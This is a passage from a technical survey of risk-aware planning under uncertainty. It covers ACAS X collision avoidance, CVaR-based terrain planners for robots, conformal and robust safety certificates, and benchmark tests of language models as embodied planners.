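These tests used a standard model of pilot response, and Holland and colleagues left varied response models for future work. The 59% therefore doesn't show how well ACAS X works when pilots respond late. In 2026 The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts by 65% but collision risk by only 20%. It didn't explain how either figure was calculated, so the 20% may not be comparable with the 59%.

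Optimisation still required human judgement. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They went through nine versions in 15 months, changing the penalties and inspecting the results each time. This was still much faster than rewriting the rules of TCAS.

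### Approved but not yet in service

The FAA approved a technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022. By September 2023, no company had applied to certify a product under the new standard, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). The Air Current reported in spring 2026 that the agency had still not certified a commercial version for airplanes.

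European law has allowed airliners to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS since March 2025, FlightGlobal reported. But airlines there had not started using it by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). A product manager at ACSS, which makes such systems, told AIN he expects ACAS Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress acts. US rules require it only on completely new aircraft types, not on new aircraft of existing types.

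Pressure to adopt ACAS X faster has grown since January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing aircraft that must carry TCAS.

ACAS Xa might not have prevented this collision. Wagner (2026) presents a simulation in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* in which ACAS Xa warned of traffic eight seconds earlier than TCAS. But below 900 feet, neither system tells the pilots of a descending aircraft to climb or descend, however good its transition model is, and the collision happened at about 300 feet. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulations of ACAS Xa, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

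### Is the pilot model right?

The statistical model of encounters comes from radar recordings, but Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose the 1/6 to give an average delay of five seconds. It makes zero the most common delay, which is implausible for a person who has to hear an instruction and move the controls. Radar recordings show that the strength of the response also varies, but every pilot in their model who responds does so with the same acceleration.

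In the simulations, the policies tolerated a wrong assumption about how pilots handle changed advice. The linear policy worked well with quadratic-model pilots, and the quadratic policy had only 9% more near collisions than the linear one with linear-model pilots. But both models use the same average delays and assume that every pilot eventually responds if the advisory stays on long enough.

Real pilots often don't. The FAA said in 2025 that 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend, as The Air Current reports. In the 1/6 model, only 2.6% of pilots have still not responded after 20 seconds. Suppose instead that a third of pilots never respond and the rest follow the 1/6 rule. In the example of two level aircraft, an advisory issued 20 seconds ahead would then work 62% of the time instead of 94%, and no earlier advisory could work more than 67% of the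 time. (The true effect is probably smaller, since some pilots may ignore an advisory because they can see that there is no danger.)

Pilots' behaviour also depends on the system. The Air Current cites studies in which pilots were more likely to react to advisories when there were fewer nuisance alerts. A planner that treats the response rate as fixed leaves out this benefit of avoiding unnecessary alerts. If ACAS X makes pilots more responsive, a model based on how they respond to TCAS will underestimate how responsive they are.

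The model can also leave out a type of encounter. Early ACAS X tables did not explicitly model aircraft approaching parallel runways, which fly close together on purpose. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS in those encounters. The developers responded with a separate version, ACAS Xo, with its own table for such approaches.

### Checking a table with millions of entries

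An engineer can read a rule in TCAS and ask whether it makes sense, but the optimised table in ACAS X lists costs for millions of states without giving reasons. Its developers therefore plotted the system's advice for chosen situations, with relative altitude on one axis and time on the other, and examined hundreds of individual encounters. This can reveal odd behaviour like the ten reversals, but plots and simulations cover only some situations.

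In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to find the positions from which each advisory prevents a collision, provided that the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration, and that the intruder holds a steady course. They checked the proof by computer and compared the result with an early version of ACAS X, whose advice conflicted with their safety conditions in some situations.

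The proof uses a worst-case constraint instead of an average over pilots, so it doesn't depend on the 1/6. It doesn't cover pilots who respond later than the limit. The table can conflict with the proof without being wrong, because every available advisory may carry some risk when the aircraft are already close.

Verification became harder when researchers proposed replacing the large tables with neural networks, which use far less memory but only approximate the original values. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range, and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu. One such statement is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within set limits on distance and speed. The program proved several statements and found a counterexample to another.

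An error in a network's compressed values could give the wrong advisory the highest score and send the pilot towards the other aircraft. Certifying such networks is still a research problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes a solution and tries it on HCAS and VCAS, two open-source prototypes inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

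## Robots on rough ground, where harm comes in degrees

A robot on rough ground can suffer different degrees of harm, whereas a mid-air collision either happens or doesn't. The robot might lose a minute in mud, scrape its side on a rock or fall down a shaft. A limit on the probability of a violation treats all of these alike if they all count as violations. Some planners for such robots therefore consider the average loss in the worst cases.

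Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) present one of these planners, STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning), as a way for robots to explore caves, mines and abandoned buildings without a map.

### The average of the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst given fraction of outcomes. For a loss Z and a fraction α, it is

CVaR(Z, α) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / α }

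The formula takes a threshold z and adds the average excess over it, divided by α. The sum is smallest when z is the loss at which the worst fraction α begins, and it then equals the average loss within that fraction. CVaR is the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible loss as α shrinks.

Suppose a robot can cross a gravel slope or follow a ledge. The slope carries a penalty of 8 or 12, with equal probability. The ledge carries a penalty of 5 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls and the penalty is 105. Both routes have an average penalty of 10.

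| Worst fraction, α | Gravel slope | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 12 | 15 |
| 10% | 12 | 55 |
| 5% | 12 | 105 |

In the worst 10% of runs on the ledge, half end in a fall and half cost 5, so the average is 55. A planner that minimises the average rates the routes as equal, while one that minimises CVaR prefers the slope at any α below 1. (Fan and colleagues number the levels the other way round, so their 0.95 means the worst 5%. Here α always means the worst fraction.)

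### Yes-or-no harms

CVaR is no improvement on a probability limit if every violation is equally bad. Let the loss be 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a violation. If p is below α, violations make up a fraction p/α of the worst outcomes. If p is α or more, all of the worst outcomes are violations. Therefore

CVaR = min(p/α, 1)

With α = 5%, requiring CVaR to be at most 0.2 is the same as requiring the violation probability p to be at most 1%. Minimising CVaR can even lose information, since violation probabilities of 5% and 60% both give a CVaR of 1.

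Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR limit accounts for how bad a fall is. Suppose the loss from falling off the ledge is 1,005 instead of 105, and the probability of a fall is still 5%. A chance constraint treats the two ledges alike, but CVaR over the worst 5% of runs rises from 105 to 1,005. A CVaR limit also implies a probability limit. If the average loss in the worst 5% of runs is at most 50, the probability of a loss above 50 is at most 5%. To use CVaR, someone still has to decide how much worse a fall is than a scrape.

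### From laser readings to a route

STEP repeats these steps as the robot moves:

1. Combine recent laser readings into a grid map of the ground's height. Cells with few readings get a higher uncertainty.
2. Estimate several hazards in each cell, including collisions, high steps, tipping over, poor contact with the ground and slippage. Each estimate has a mean and a variance.
3. Add the hazards up, with weights, to get the cell's traversal cost. This cost has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, because STEP assumes that the hazards are independent and normally distributed.
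4. Calculate the CVaR of each cell's cost.
5. Find a path to the goal that minimises the sum of these CVaRs plus a small charge for distance.
6. Plan the next stretch of motion in detail, staying close to the path and within limits on tilt and risk.

For a normally distributed cost, the formula for CVaR simplifies to

CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The multiplier of σ is 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.06 for the worst 5%.

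Suppose a heap of scrap metal has a mean cost of 0.2. From a distance, σ is 0.2, so CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.61. Close up, σ drops to 0.05 and CVaR to 0.30. STEP's maps mark anything above 0.5 as risky, so the heap counts as risky from a distance but only moderately risky up close.

The normal distribution fits rare, severe losses poorly. The cost of the ledge has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 21.8, so STEP's formula would give a CVaR of 55 over the worst 5%, about half the true value of 105. Fan, Dey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments*, trained a neural network to predict CVaR without assuming any particular distribution, and it fitted data from six underground sites better than STEP's formula did. In one case in the data, the four-legged robot tripped and fell over a row of cinder blocks up to 20 cm high,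 though it could usually step over such obstacles. However, the network learned from costs that STEP had estimated, not from measured damage, so its better fit doesn't show that those costs were right.

STEP's deterministic motion model is a more basic limitation. The planner penalizes slippery cells but still predicts that the robot will reach the next cell as intended. It doesn't calculate the chance that the robot will skid into the shaft next to the path. The uncorrected planner in the warehouse also ignored the chance of a slip. STEP relies on fast steering corrections and frequent replanning to keep the robot on its path. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) adds that STEP scores the risk of tipping over for a place on the map, not for a particular position of the vehicle and its four wheels.

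### How caution changes routes and failures

Fan, Otsu and colleagues tested different values of α in 50 simulated runs on random maps, with a goal 8 metres away. The planner usually chose short paths when it averaged over the worst 95% of outcomes, which is close to the ordinary average, but it made long detours over safer ground when it considered only the worst 5%. The simulated robot followed its path without error, and they compared path length and the highest risk along the path, not failures.

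They also tested STEP on real robots. In an abandoned subway station, lowering α made obstacles on the map larger and closed narrow openings. In a lava tube, a four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and reached every goal. The team's earlier deterministic planner had often switched back and forth between plans because noise made obstacles appear and disappear on its map.

In *ProTrav*, Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026) did count failures, in simulations of a wheeled robot driving past a cliff that its laser scanner could see only in part. Their planner generates many possible surfaces that fit the scanner's readings, calculates the traversal cost on each, and scores a place by the mean cost plus κ standard deviations, the same form as STEP's formula. If the costs were normally distributed, κ = 0.842 would correspond to CVaR over roughly the worst 47% of outcomes, and κ = 1.645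 to the worst 13%.

Each version ran ten trials on each of two routes. The harder route started and ended one metre to the side of the easier one.

| What the planner minimises | Easier route: successes | Falls | Harder route: successes | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average cost (κ = 0) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Average + 0.842 standard deviations | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
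| Average + 1.645 standard deviations | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The first version replaces all the possible surfaces with their average. Where the scanner detects nothing beyond the edge, that average is flat, so the drop disappears from the model. The deterministic planner makes the same mistake with the robot's moves. Averaging the costs instead of the surfaces was enough on the easier route, but on the harder one only the most cautious setting worked. Ten trials each are too few to distinguish eight successes from nine, but the difference between none and nine is far too large to be chance.

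Caution made no difference to success on a simulated mountain, where the scanner had a good view of the ground. All four versions completed every trial.

A cautious planner may find no acceptable route at all. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper also titled *STEP*, describe a robot that then accepts more risk in stages until it finds a route. They used this version in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition. *TravSUITE* (2026) adjusts the accepted risk continuously, allowing less when the vehicle is moving fast and more when it is barely moving. These adjustments make sense when staying put also has drawbacks, but a limit that is relaxed whenever it rules out every route is not a safety constraint.

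### Predicting the skid itself

Later planners include slip in the motion model. *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments* (Cai, Everett and colleagues, 2022) describes wheel slip by *traction*, the robot's actual speed divided by its commanded speed. The paper's planner learns a distribution of traction for each kind of ground, simulates a planned motion many times with traction drawn at random from these distributions, and minimises the CVaR of the total cost. In simulation, it reached the goal more often and faster than planners that assumed no slip or average traction.

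Average traction can be misleading because it may be a value that never occurs. Suppose a patch of bushes has a traction of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, which traps the robot. The average is 0.63, so a planner that uses it predicts a slow but certain crossing, when the robot actually gets stuck 30% of the time. *EVORA* (2023) tested vegetation with this kind of two-peaked distribution and again found that planning on CVaR beat planning on average traction.

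Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, go further and predict where the vehicle will actually go, including its steering corrections. Their planner generates 30 possible runs for each of 100 candidate paths. It normally rejects a path unless at least 80% of those runs stay within a metre of it and complete most of its length. It then ranks the remaining paths by expected progress towards the goal and by the CVaR of deviation and lost progress over the worst 10% of runs (three of the 30).

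In 50 simulated trials on each of three terrains, the vehicle got stuck or tipped over in 2–4% of trials, compared with 26–48% with two other planners. The planners differed in too many ways to tell how much of this difference came from CVaR. In a separate test, the predictions were too pessimistic about the worst-rated paths and slightly too optimistic about the best-rated ones. On the 61 paths with a predicted chance of success below 80%, the average prediction was 7%, but the vehicle succeeded on 21%. On each of 485 other paths, all 30 predicted runs succeeded, but the vehicle failed on four of these paths. At that failure rate of 0.8%, it would have a 56% chance of failing at least once over 100 such paths.

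### One bad step or one bad run

A planner can apply CVaR once, to the total cost of the run, or separately at every step. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, survey methods of both kinds. The stepwise version works backwards like value iteration, but with CVaR in place of the average:

CVaR(cost₁ + CVaR(cost₂ + CVaR(cost₃ + …)))

The two versions can lead to different policies. Suppose α is 10% and a robot is about to cross a slope. With probability 0.9 it stays on the path, and the total cost of the run is 10. With probability 0.1 it slips into a gully and must choose a way out. If it takes the long way, the total cost is 60. If it climbs the steep bank, the total cost is 40 with probability 0.9 and 140 with probability 0.1, which is 50 on average.

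| CVaR over the worst 10% | Steep bank | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, calculated before the start | 50 | 60 |
| Remaining outcomes, calculated in the gully | 140 | 60 |
| Stepwise, calculated before the start | 140 | 60 |

Before the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those in which the robot slips, so the whole-run version compares the average cost of those runs and chooses the bank. But if the robot slips and plans again with the same α, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes on the bank have a cost of 140. The robot then switches to the long way, even though its original plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

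The robot can keep to the original plan by storing the threshold z from the formula for CVaR. Before the start, z = 40 is one of the best choices. In the gully, the average excess over 40 is 10 for the bank and 20 for the long way, so the bank is still better. In general, a planner that keeps z fixed has to include the cost so far in the state, as the delivery robot's planner did.

The stepwise version avoids the reversal because it already plans to take the long way before the start. But its score of 140 for the bank is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs, not the worst 10%, because it takes the worst 10% twice. With more steps, the fraction can become far smaller, so a designer who chooses α = 10% may get a much more cautious robot than intended.

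STEP uses the stepwise version, so it can add up the CVaRs of the cells. Suppose a path crosses 25 cells, each with a mean cost of 1 and an independent standard deviation of 1. With α = 5%, the sum of the CVaRs is 77, but the CVaR of the total cost is only 35, because high costs in some cells are partly offset by low costs in others. If another path had a fixed cost of 50, a planner using the stepwise version would choose that path, while one using the whole-run version would choose the first. The sum matches the CVaR of the total cost if a single error, such as a wrong estimate of the robot's position, affects all 25 cells equally.

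Cai's and Mundane's planners calculate CVaR over a whole stretch of motion and then replan, so they can reverse an earlier choice, as the robot in the gully did.

### Entropic risk

Another measure, *entropic risk*, gives the same answer stepwise as for the whole run. Its formula is

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βZ)]

When β is close to zero, the entropic risk is close to the average loss. A larger β gives more weight to large losses. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the planner can work through the steps one at a time and still get the entropic risk of the total. With β = 0.01, the steep bank has an entropic risk of 56 and the long way 60, so the robot chooses the bank both before the start and in the gully. With β = 0.02, the bank's risk rises to 65, and the robot chooses the long way both times.

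Akella and colleagues trace the use of this measure in MDPs to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, and researchers still plan with it. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that should explore three rooms equally but may suffer irreparable damage on the way into the third. Trying to enter the third room is the better policy when β is low, but when β is high it is better to keep moving between the first two.

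However, β is hard to interpret. A CVaR level of 5% refers to the worst 5% of outcomes, but β = 0.01 has no such plain meaning, and its effect depends on the unit of cost. If a designer switches to a unit half as large, every cost in the gully example doubles. With β still at 0.01, the bank now scores 129 and the long way 120, so the robot chooses a different route even though the gully hasn't changed. CVaR would double for both routes, so the choice would stay the same.

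## Planning with a transition model learned from data

In the gully example, the planner's model included the robot's true chance of slipping, one in ten. A real robot has to estimate that probability from experience, and the probabilities of the rarest slips are the hardest to estimate. Even with nine months of radar recordings, the designers of the aircraft warning system had to choose the pilots' response rate themselves.

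### How many trials a rare slip takes

Suppose a robot makes n trial moves and never slips. If its true slip probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So we can be 95% confident that the slip probability is at most about 3/n. This limit is 3% after 100 moves without a slip and 0.03% after 10,000.

Suppose the robot has to make 1,000 moves beside a drop, with a total risk of at most 1%. By the compounding formula from the cliff example, each move may carry a risk of only 0.001%, so the engineers need about 300,000 trial moves without a slip. At one move per second, that takes three and a half days. If the robot slips once during the trial, they need about 470,000 moves in total.

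The engineers could test whole runs instead. If 300 runs of 1,000 moves all go well, the risk per run is at most 1%. This also takes 300,000 moves, but they no longer have to assume that slips are independent and equally likely on every move. But the result covers only the policy they tested, while a transition model can be used to evaluate any policy.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample whole runs in this way. Their method also finds states whose safety is uncertain and trains the policy further from those states, so this training doesn't depend on the agent reaching them by chance. They assume that runs during training are representative of runs after deployment.

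A small error in the estimated slip rate matters more as the horizon grows. Suppose the robot slips once in 10,000 trial moves, which suggests a rate of 0.01%. As with the 20-move trial in the first section, the true rate could easily be higher. The table shows what happens if the true rate is 0.02%.

| Moves | Predicted risk (0.01% per move) | Actual risk (0.02% per move) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
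| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% |

Errors elsewhere in the model can have the same effect as slips, even if the robot's moves are repeatable. In *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, Zhang and Ornik (2026) consider a robot that has to cross areas where it cannot measure its position. It chooses its controls in advance, using an estimated model of its motion. If the model is wrong, the robot may leave the area on the wrong side. Their planner treats each possible exit as a random outcome and solves the resulting MDP, so it can compare a shortcut through one of these areas with a longer route.

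Unlike a slip, a model error repeats. A robot that leaves on the wrong side because of a model error will probably do so again if it uses the same controls. Trying again did not help the rover with the stuck gate either.

### From prediction errors to regions

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCORS, a method for systems whose transition model is unknown. A neural network learns to predict a single next state from the current state and action. ReCORS then surrounds that prediction with a region that contains the true next state with a stated probability.

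The regions come from *conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. (The rover's Gaussian process, by contrast, assumed a particular kind of hazard map.) For a single move, it works as follows:

1. Collect n moves that the network did not see in training, and measure how far each prediction was from the true next state.
2. Choose a miss probability, α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
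3. For a new move, the region contains every state within distance q of the prediction.

If the new move comes from the same source as the held-out moves, its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out moves and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest held-out error. If q is 4 cm, a new move has at least a 90% chance of ending within 4 cm of the prediction.

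Such a region can leave out every slip. Suppose five of the 99 moves were slips of a metre and the rest ended within 4 cm of the prediction. The 90th smallest error is at most 4 cm, so the region contains none of the slips, yet the 90% coverage is still correct. With α = 0.05, q would be a metre, and the region would be that large everywhere, including on dry floor. The 90% coverage is also an average over all situations. If all five slips happened on one wet patch, the small region could fail there almost every time.

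Conformal prediction needs about as much data as the 3/n rule to give the same confidence. With 99 held-out moves, α can be as low as 1%, but that is an average over all the sets of 99 moves that the engineers might have collected. About one set in twenty gives a region that new moves miss more than 3% of the time, and 3% is also the limit that the 3/n rule puts on the slip rate after 99 clean moves.

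**Extending the regions over the horizon.** To look several steps ahead, ReCORS has the network predict the first state from the starting state, the second from that prediction, and so on up to the horizon K. Errors build up, so a region sized for one step is too small for step 20. Ma and colleagues therefore use 1,000 complete runs to compare the prediction for each step with the true state at that step, which gives each step's region its own radius.

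All K regions have to hold at once. One way to ensure this is to divide α among the steps using Boole's inequality, as in risk allocation. With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%. With 1,000 runs, an equal split works for at most 100 steps, because 1,000 errors can't guarantee a miss probability below 1/1,001. The other way is to score each run by its largest error at any step, after weighting the steps to keep the regions small. The two methods gave almost the same result in most of the tests.

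**What the certificate covers.** A starting state passes if none of its K regions touches an unsafe state. If V of N new starting states pass, the theorem gives this lower limit on the probability of a safe run:

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The first factor is the share of starting states that pass, reduced to allow for the limited sample. The second allows for runs that leave their regions, and the third allows for an unusually lucky sample.

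Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83, so no policy could get a certificate above 83%, however safe it was. Certifying a risk of 1% would require α below 1%, which would enlarge the regions and make it harder for a starting state to pass.

The certificate also depends on conditions staying the same. The calibration runs must use the final policy and draw starting states from the same distribution as in actual use. If the engineers retrain the policy or the wind picks up, they need new runs. The method assumes that the agent can observe its state perfectly, and Ma and colleagues consider removing this assumption the most important problem left to solve.

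The theorem also requires the regions to hold with probability 1 − α from every starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. The misses could all fall on starting states that passed, so the bound should subtract α from the fraction that pass instead of multiplying that fraction by 1 − α. This makes little difference if 97% of starting states pass (87.0% instead of 87.3%, before the last factor), but if only half pass, it lowers the figure from 45% to 40%.

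### Safe drones that went nowhere

ReCORS trains the policy and the regions together. It rewards the policy for doing its task, keeping the regions away from unsafe states, and keeping them small. The horizon starts short and gets longer during training. Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning in seven simulated settings, including balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone past obstacles.

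On the cart, where each step lasts 0.05 seconds, ReCORS had a useful certificate for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the other methods had one beyond 20 steps (1 second).

RESPO and CRPO matched ReCORS's certificates for long drone flights, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place, and these drones earned almost no reward. ReCORS earned much more. In some other settings, rival methods earned more than ReCORS, but always with poor safety.

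Ma and colleagues also measured how often each policy broke the safety constraints over runs much longer than they could certify. ReCORS broke them on very few time steps, either far fewer than the other methods or about as few as the best of them.

The equations of motion for the cart, the car and the drones contain no random term, so the regions in those tests had to cover the network's errors, not slips. The theory allows for slips, but these tests provide little evidence of how large the regions become when moves often go wrong.

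### Planning against the worst plausible model

A robust MDP, as described in the first section, replaces each probability with a set of candidates. The simplest kind is the *interval MDP*, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) defines the best policy as the one that does best when an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the bounds. *Robust value iteration* finds it. If R(s) is the probability of eventually falling from state s, the update is

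Rₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Rₖ(s′)

The only change from ordinary value iteration is the maximum over P, the probabilities that the intervals allow. To find the worst P, the planner first assigns every outcome its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous outcome and raising each to its upper bound until none is left.

Suppose a robot can take a new path along a ledge, and its engineers have tried the path a few hundred times.

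| Outcome | Risk of falling from there | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the path | 0% | 0.950 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.91 |
| Drifts to the edge | 10% | 0.045 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.08 |
| Falls at once | 100% | 0.005 | 0.001–0.01 | 0.01 |

The new path's estimated risk is 0.045 × 10% + 0.5% = 0.95%, and its worst-case risk is 0.08 × 10% + 1% = 1.8%. Robots have used the old path for years, and its estimated risk is 1.5%, with an interval from 1.4% to 1.6%. An ordinary planner takes the new path, because 0.95% is less than 1.5%. A robust planner takes the old path, because 1.6% is less than 1.8%, even though the old path is more dangerous if the estimates are right.

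More data reduces this drawback. In the next table, the robot has slipped off a ledge on 0.2% of its trial moves and must now make ten moves along it. The worst case assumes that the true slip rate is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

| Trial moves | Slips | Estimated risk over ten moves | Worst-case risk over ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
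| 50,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.3% |

With a risk bound of 5%, a robust planner would avoid the ledge after 500 trial moves and use it after 5,000.

A model with many transitions needs wider intervals, because all the intervals have to be right at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an interval MDP from recorded data so that the true model lies inside it with a stated probability. It then uses the worst-case probabilities to compute a *shield*, a filter that blocks actions that are too risky. If a model has 1,000 transitions and the stated probability is 95%, Boole's inequality shows that a 99.995% probability for each interval is enough. The upper limit after n clean moves is then 9.9/n instead of 3/n, so reaching the same limit takes more than three times as much data.

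As with the rover's safe set, the guarantee can fail if the model omits a kind of slip, because that slip then has a probability of 0 in the model.

The worst case is also pessimistic because it combines the worst values from every state. If engineers estimated the slip rate separately in 100 cells, some true rates would be above the estimates and others below, but the planner assumes all 100 are at their upper limits.

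Using structure in the problem can reduce the data needed. Suppose a robot's state consists of its position and one of ten battery levels, and the battery level doesn't affect slipping. The engineers can pool the data from all ten levels, which gives them ten times as many moves from which to estimate each slip rate. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) applies this idea and gives a lower limit on the policy's performance after any number of samples.

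*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) reduces the caution in another way. It builds an interval MDP from transition counts and plans against the worst case, but the true model doesn't have to lie inside the intervals. It uses the intervals only to find a good policy, then certifies that policy's safety directly from data. Intervals that are too narrow may lead to a poor policy, but they don't invalidate the certificate.

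### When a learned model predicts the average

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings, often from camera images. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 163 works on the safety of these models and note that they may be deterministic or probabilistic.

A deterministic network can leave slips out of its predictions even when its training data contains them. If it learns by minimising squared error, its best prediction is the average next state. The robot from the first section slips on one move in ten, equally often to the north and south. Its average position after a move east is 0.9 cells to the east, exactly in the middle row. The northward and southward slips cancel out, however many the data contains. A planner that uses this network makes almost the same predictions as a deterministic planner,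 so it doesn't account for the risk of slipping into a stairwell to the north.

Training several networks and checking whether they disagree can show where there is too little data, but not where actions slip, because with enough data all the networks converge on the same average outcome. To represent the slips, a network has to predict a distribution with separate peaks for distinct outcomes.

Other designs can lose the same information. Some world models predict only what the planner needs to earn reward, and Wang and colleagues warn that these may omit alternative outcomes and facts that matter for safety. Such a model can fail to distinguish two situations with the same expected reward, even though an action is safe in only one of them. Models that predict the positions of objects can miss rare objects and cases where several futures are possible.

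Planning makes the model's errors worse because they accumulate over an imagined run and the planner tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the planner compares 100 paths that all have a true risk of 10%, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest predicted risk will average about 2.5%, so the planner could accept that path under a 5% limit even though its true risk is 10%.

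Some programs use the world model only in training, where the policy learns from runs simulated by the model. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy can keep the model's biases even when it later runs without the model.

### Language models as planners

Roboticists increasingly use large language models to turn an instruction into a sequence of actions. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of these plans on DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks.

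In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The language model receives a formal description of the task, including the fact that a child is near the table, but no list of dangerous actions. A program then follows the model's plan step by step and checks whether it reaches the goal and whether any action causes harm.

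Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview was the best planner and failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous for more than 28%. GPT-5, with the highest reasoning setting, had the best safety record, and 81% of its workable plans were safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 48%. (These tests date from November 2025, and all three developers have since released stronger models.)

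Among the 18 open-source models, the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Multiplying the two shares gives a close estimate of how often a model completes a task safely. Larger open-source models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

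DESPITE does not measure slips because its formal model is deterministic, which Zhang and colleagues list among its limitations. The program checks only the intended result of each action, so a plan that has the robot carry a pan of hot oil past a child can count as safe even if a real robot would sometimes spill the oil.

### Language models on slippery ice

A few recent experiments test language models on moves that can slip. They use Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. Each move has a one-third chance of going in the intended direction and a one-third chance of going to either side. Because a move never goes backwards, an agent next to a hole is sure to avoid it by moving directly away. Good play therefore often means moving away from the goal or pushing against a wall.

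In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave three models the map, the rules and the slip probabilities, and asked them for one move at a time. Jev is a commercial model that chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. Each model played 500 random maps.

| Player | Reached the goal | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 74.8% | 61.1 |
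| Jev | 13.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% | 8.5 |
| Random moves | 6.6% | 14.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.2% | 14.0 |

Jev moved right or down, towards the goal, in all but two of its 4,354 decisions, although the best move was left or up in about half of them. Its runs averaged 8.7 moves but could have lasted at least 100, so most of its failures must have been falls.

Explaining the right strategy to Jev did not help much. Its failure largely disappeared only when Deußer and colleagues listed the cells where each move could end. So Jev could choose well between known outcomes but did not work them out from the rules. A simple remedy might be to have ordinary software compute the possible outcomes and include them in the question.

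All three models had to answer without reasoning first. Deußer and colleagues expect that reasoning would improve the results of the two open models, Qwen and Gemma.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, calculated the risk exactly instead of counting falls. Their program prompts the language model for a move in every cell the agent could reach, and these moves form a policy. A *model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities of events, then finds the chance of falling into the water under that policy.

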